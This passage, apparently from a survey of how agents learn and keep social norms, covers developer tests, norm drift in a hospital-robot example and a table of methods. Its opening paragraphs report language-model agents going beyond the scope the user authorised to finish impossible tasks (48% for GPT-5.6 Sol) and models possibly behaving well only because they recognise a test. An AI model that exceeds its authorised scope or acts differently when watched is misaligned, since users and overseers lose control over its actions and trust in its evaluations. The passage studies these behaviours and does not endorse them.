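The crossing game by Yang and colleagues is one of the few recent tests with real people. For capable language-model agents, the closest evidence concerns a different norm, staying within the job that the user has authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond the authorised target to complete it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra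 did so 0% of the time. Astra's true rate could still be above zero, depending on the number of runs. Even 50 clean runs, for example, would be consistent with a rate of 5.8%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol.

Good results for one version of an agent do not carry over to the next. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

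These are the developer's own tests, and a capable model may recognise them as tests. OpenAI names this as a limitation of its results. The problem seems to be growing. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's account of OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, repeating the test won't show how it behaves otherwise, so the developer has to compare the results with what the model does in ordinary use.

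### When the norm changes after training

A robot that passes every test can still become out of date if the norm changes. Suppose the hospital keeps recording its porters, who used to push in on 2% of trips, and one week they push in on 5 trips out of 50. If nothing had changed, the chance of five or more in a week would be about 0.3%, so a weekly check with this threshold would raise a false alarm about once in six years. After an alarm, someone still has to ask the people in the queue, because the porters may have become ruder or there may have been more emergencies that week.

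Brennan and colleagues show why it is hard to make a robot both stable and up to date. Their agent counts how often people reward each action in each situation. Suppose it starts with one imaginary case of each action being rewarded, then sees 98 cases where people reward waiting and two where they reward pushing in. It then has a 2.9% chance of pushing in. If a company trains it further in a simulator that rewards only fast delivery, that chance rises to 19% after 20 cases and 50% after 96. With ten times as much early experience, the agent takes 960 cases to reach 50%. An agent that remembers only the last 50 cases reaches 50% after about 25.

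The same numbers apply if people have really changed their minds. The 960 cases that protect the robot from a careless simulator also delay its learning when the hospital decides that robots should go first. The counts don't show whether a change is a reform or a corrupting influence, so a person has to decide which experience the agent may learn from. A built-in prohibition protects against corrupting influences because later experience cannot undo it, but it stays in force even if it was a mistake. Brennan and colleagues found that retaining earlier experience also mattered in small neural networks, though they do not claim that language models work the same way.

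How much work an update takes depends on what has changed. If people still agree on what pushing in means but care about it less, MORAL can keep its learned rewards and use new comparisons. The delivery test needed only 25 questions per run, but Peschl and colleagues spread them over eight million training steps. If the meaning has changed, the hospital also needs new demonstrations and has to infer the reward again, which took three million steps in the much smaller emergency grid.

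Asking a few questions every month can miss a change in the norm, because MORAL's questions cover only the agent's recent episodes. Once the robot has stopped pushing in, no pair of episodes will show it doing so, and nobody can say that pushing in would now be fine. Peschl and colleagues suggest using a separate exploration policy to find questions, which would have to run in a simulator if the hospital doesn't want the robot to behave rudely towards patients.

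Alcaraz describes another approach, called EvolutionaryAgent, for agents based on language models. A simulated observer gives the agents questionnaires about current norms, and the agents that score well are more likely to produce the next generation. The method can follow changing norms without new demonstrations, but only as well as the observer follows them.

### What the main methods were tested on

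Most of the methods have undergone only a few of these tests. The table lists where the norm came from in each experiment, because recovering a rule from a program is an easier test than recovering one from people.

| Method | Work | Source of the norm | Environment | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping | Wu and Lin | Simulated people | A room and two driving tasks | Three small simulations |
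| Learned reward added to the task | Peschl | A human demonstrator | Burning warehouse | 10 demonstrations |
| MORAL | Peschl and colleagues | Programs | 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids | 25 questions per main run |
| Constraint inference | Scobee and Sastry | Programs and people | 9 × 9 grid and a real room | 100 simulated demonstrations, 16 volunteers |
| Text classifier | Al Nahian and colleagues | A comic written by people | Text games | Three games |
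| Public sanctions | Vinitsky and colleagues | Other learning agents | Berry and pollution games | Two games |
| Rule induction | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Hand-written rules followed by programs | Simulated farms and river | Five norms, 68 candidate rules |
| Rewards based on human regularities | Yang and colleagues | People | Crossing game | 96 people, 3,456 encounters |
| Calculated weight | Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues | Hand-written | A path blocked by garbage | One small environment |
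| Budget for each episode | Singh and colleagues | Hand-written | Craftax | Three training runs per setting |
| Restraining bolts | Neufeld and colleagues | Hand-written | Pac-Man | One 5 × 18 maze |
| HAVA | Varys and colleagues | Hand-written rules and simulated drivers | Grid and road junction | Two simulations |
| Group value systems | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Simulated people | Firefighting and driving | Societies of 15 and 28 agents |
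| Rankings against norm avoidance | Alcaraz | Hand-written | Small deterministic cases | Six cases |
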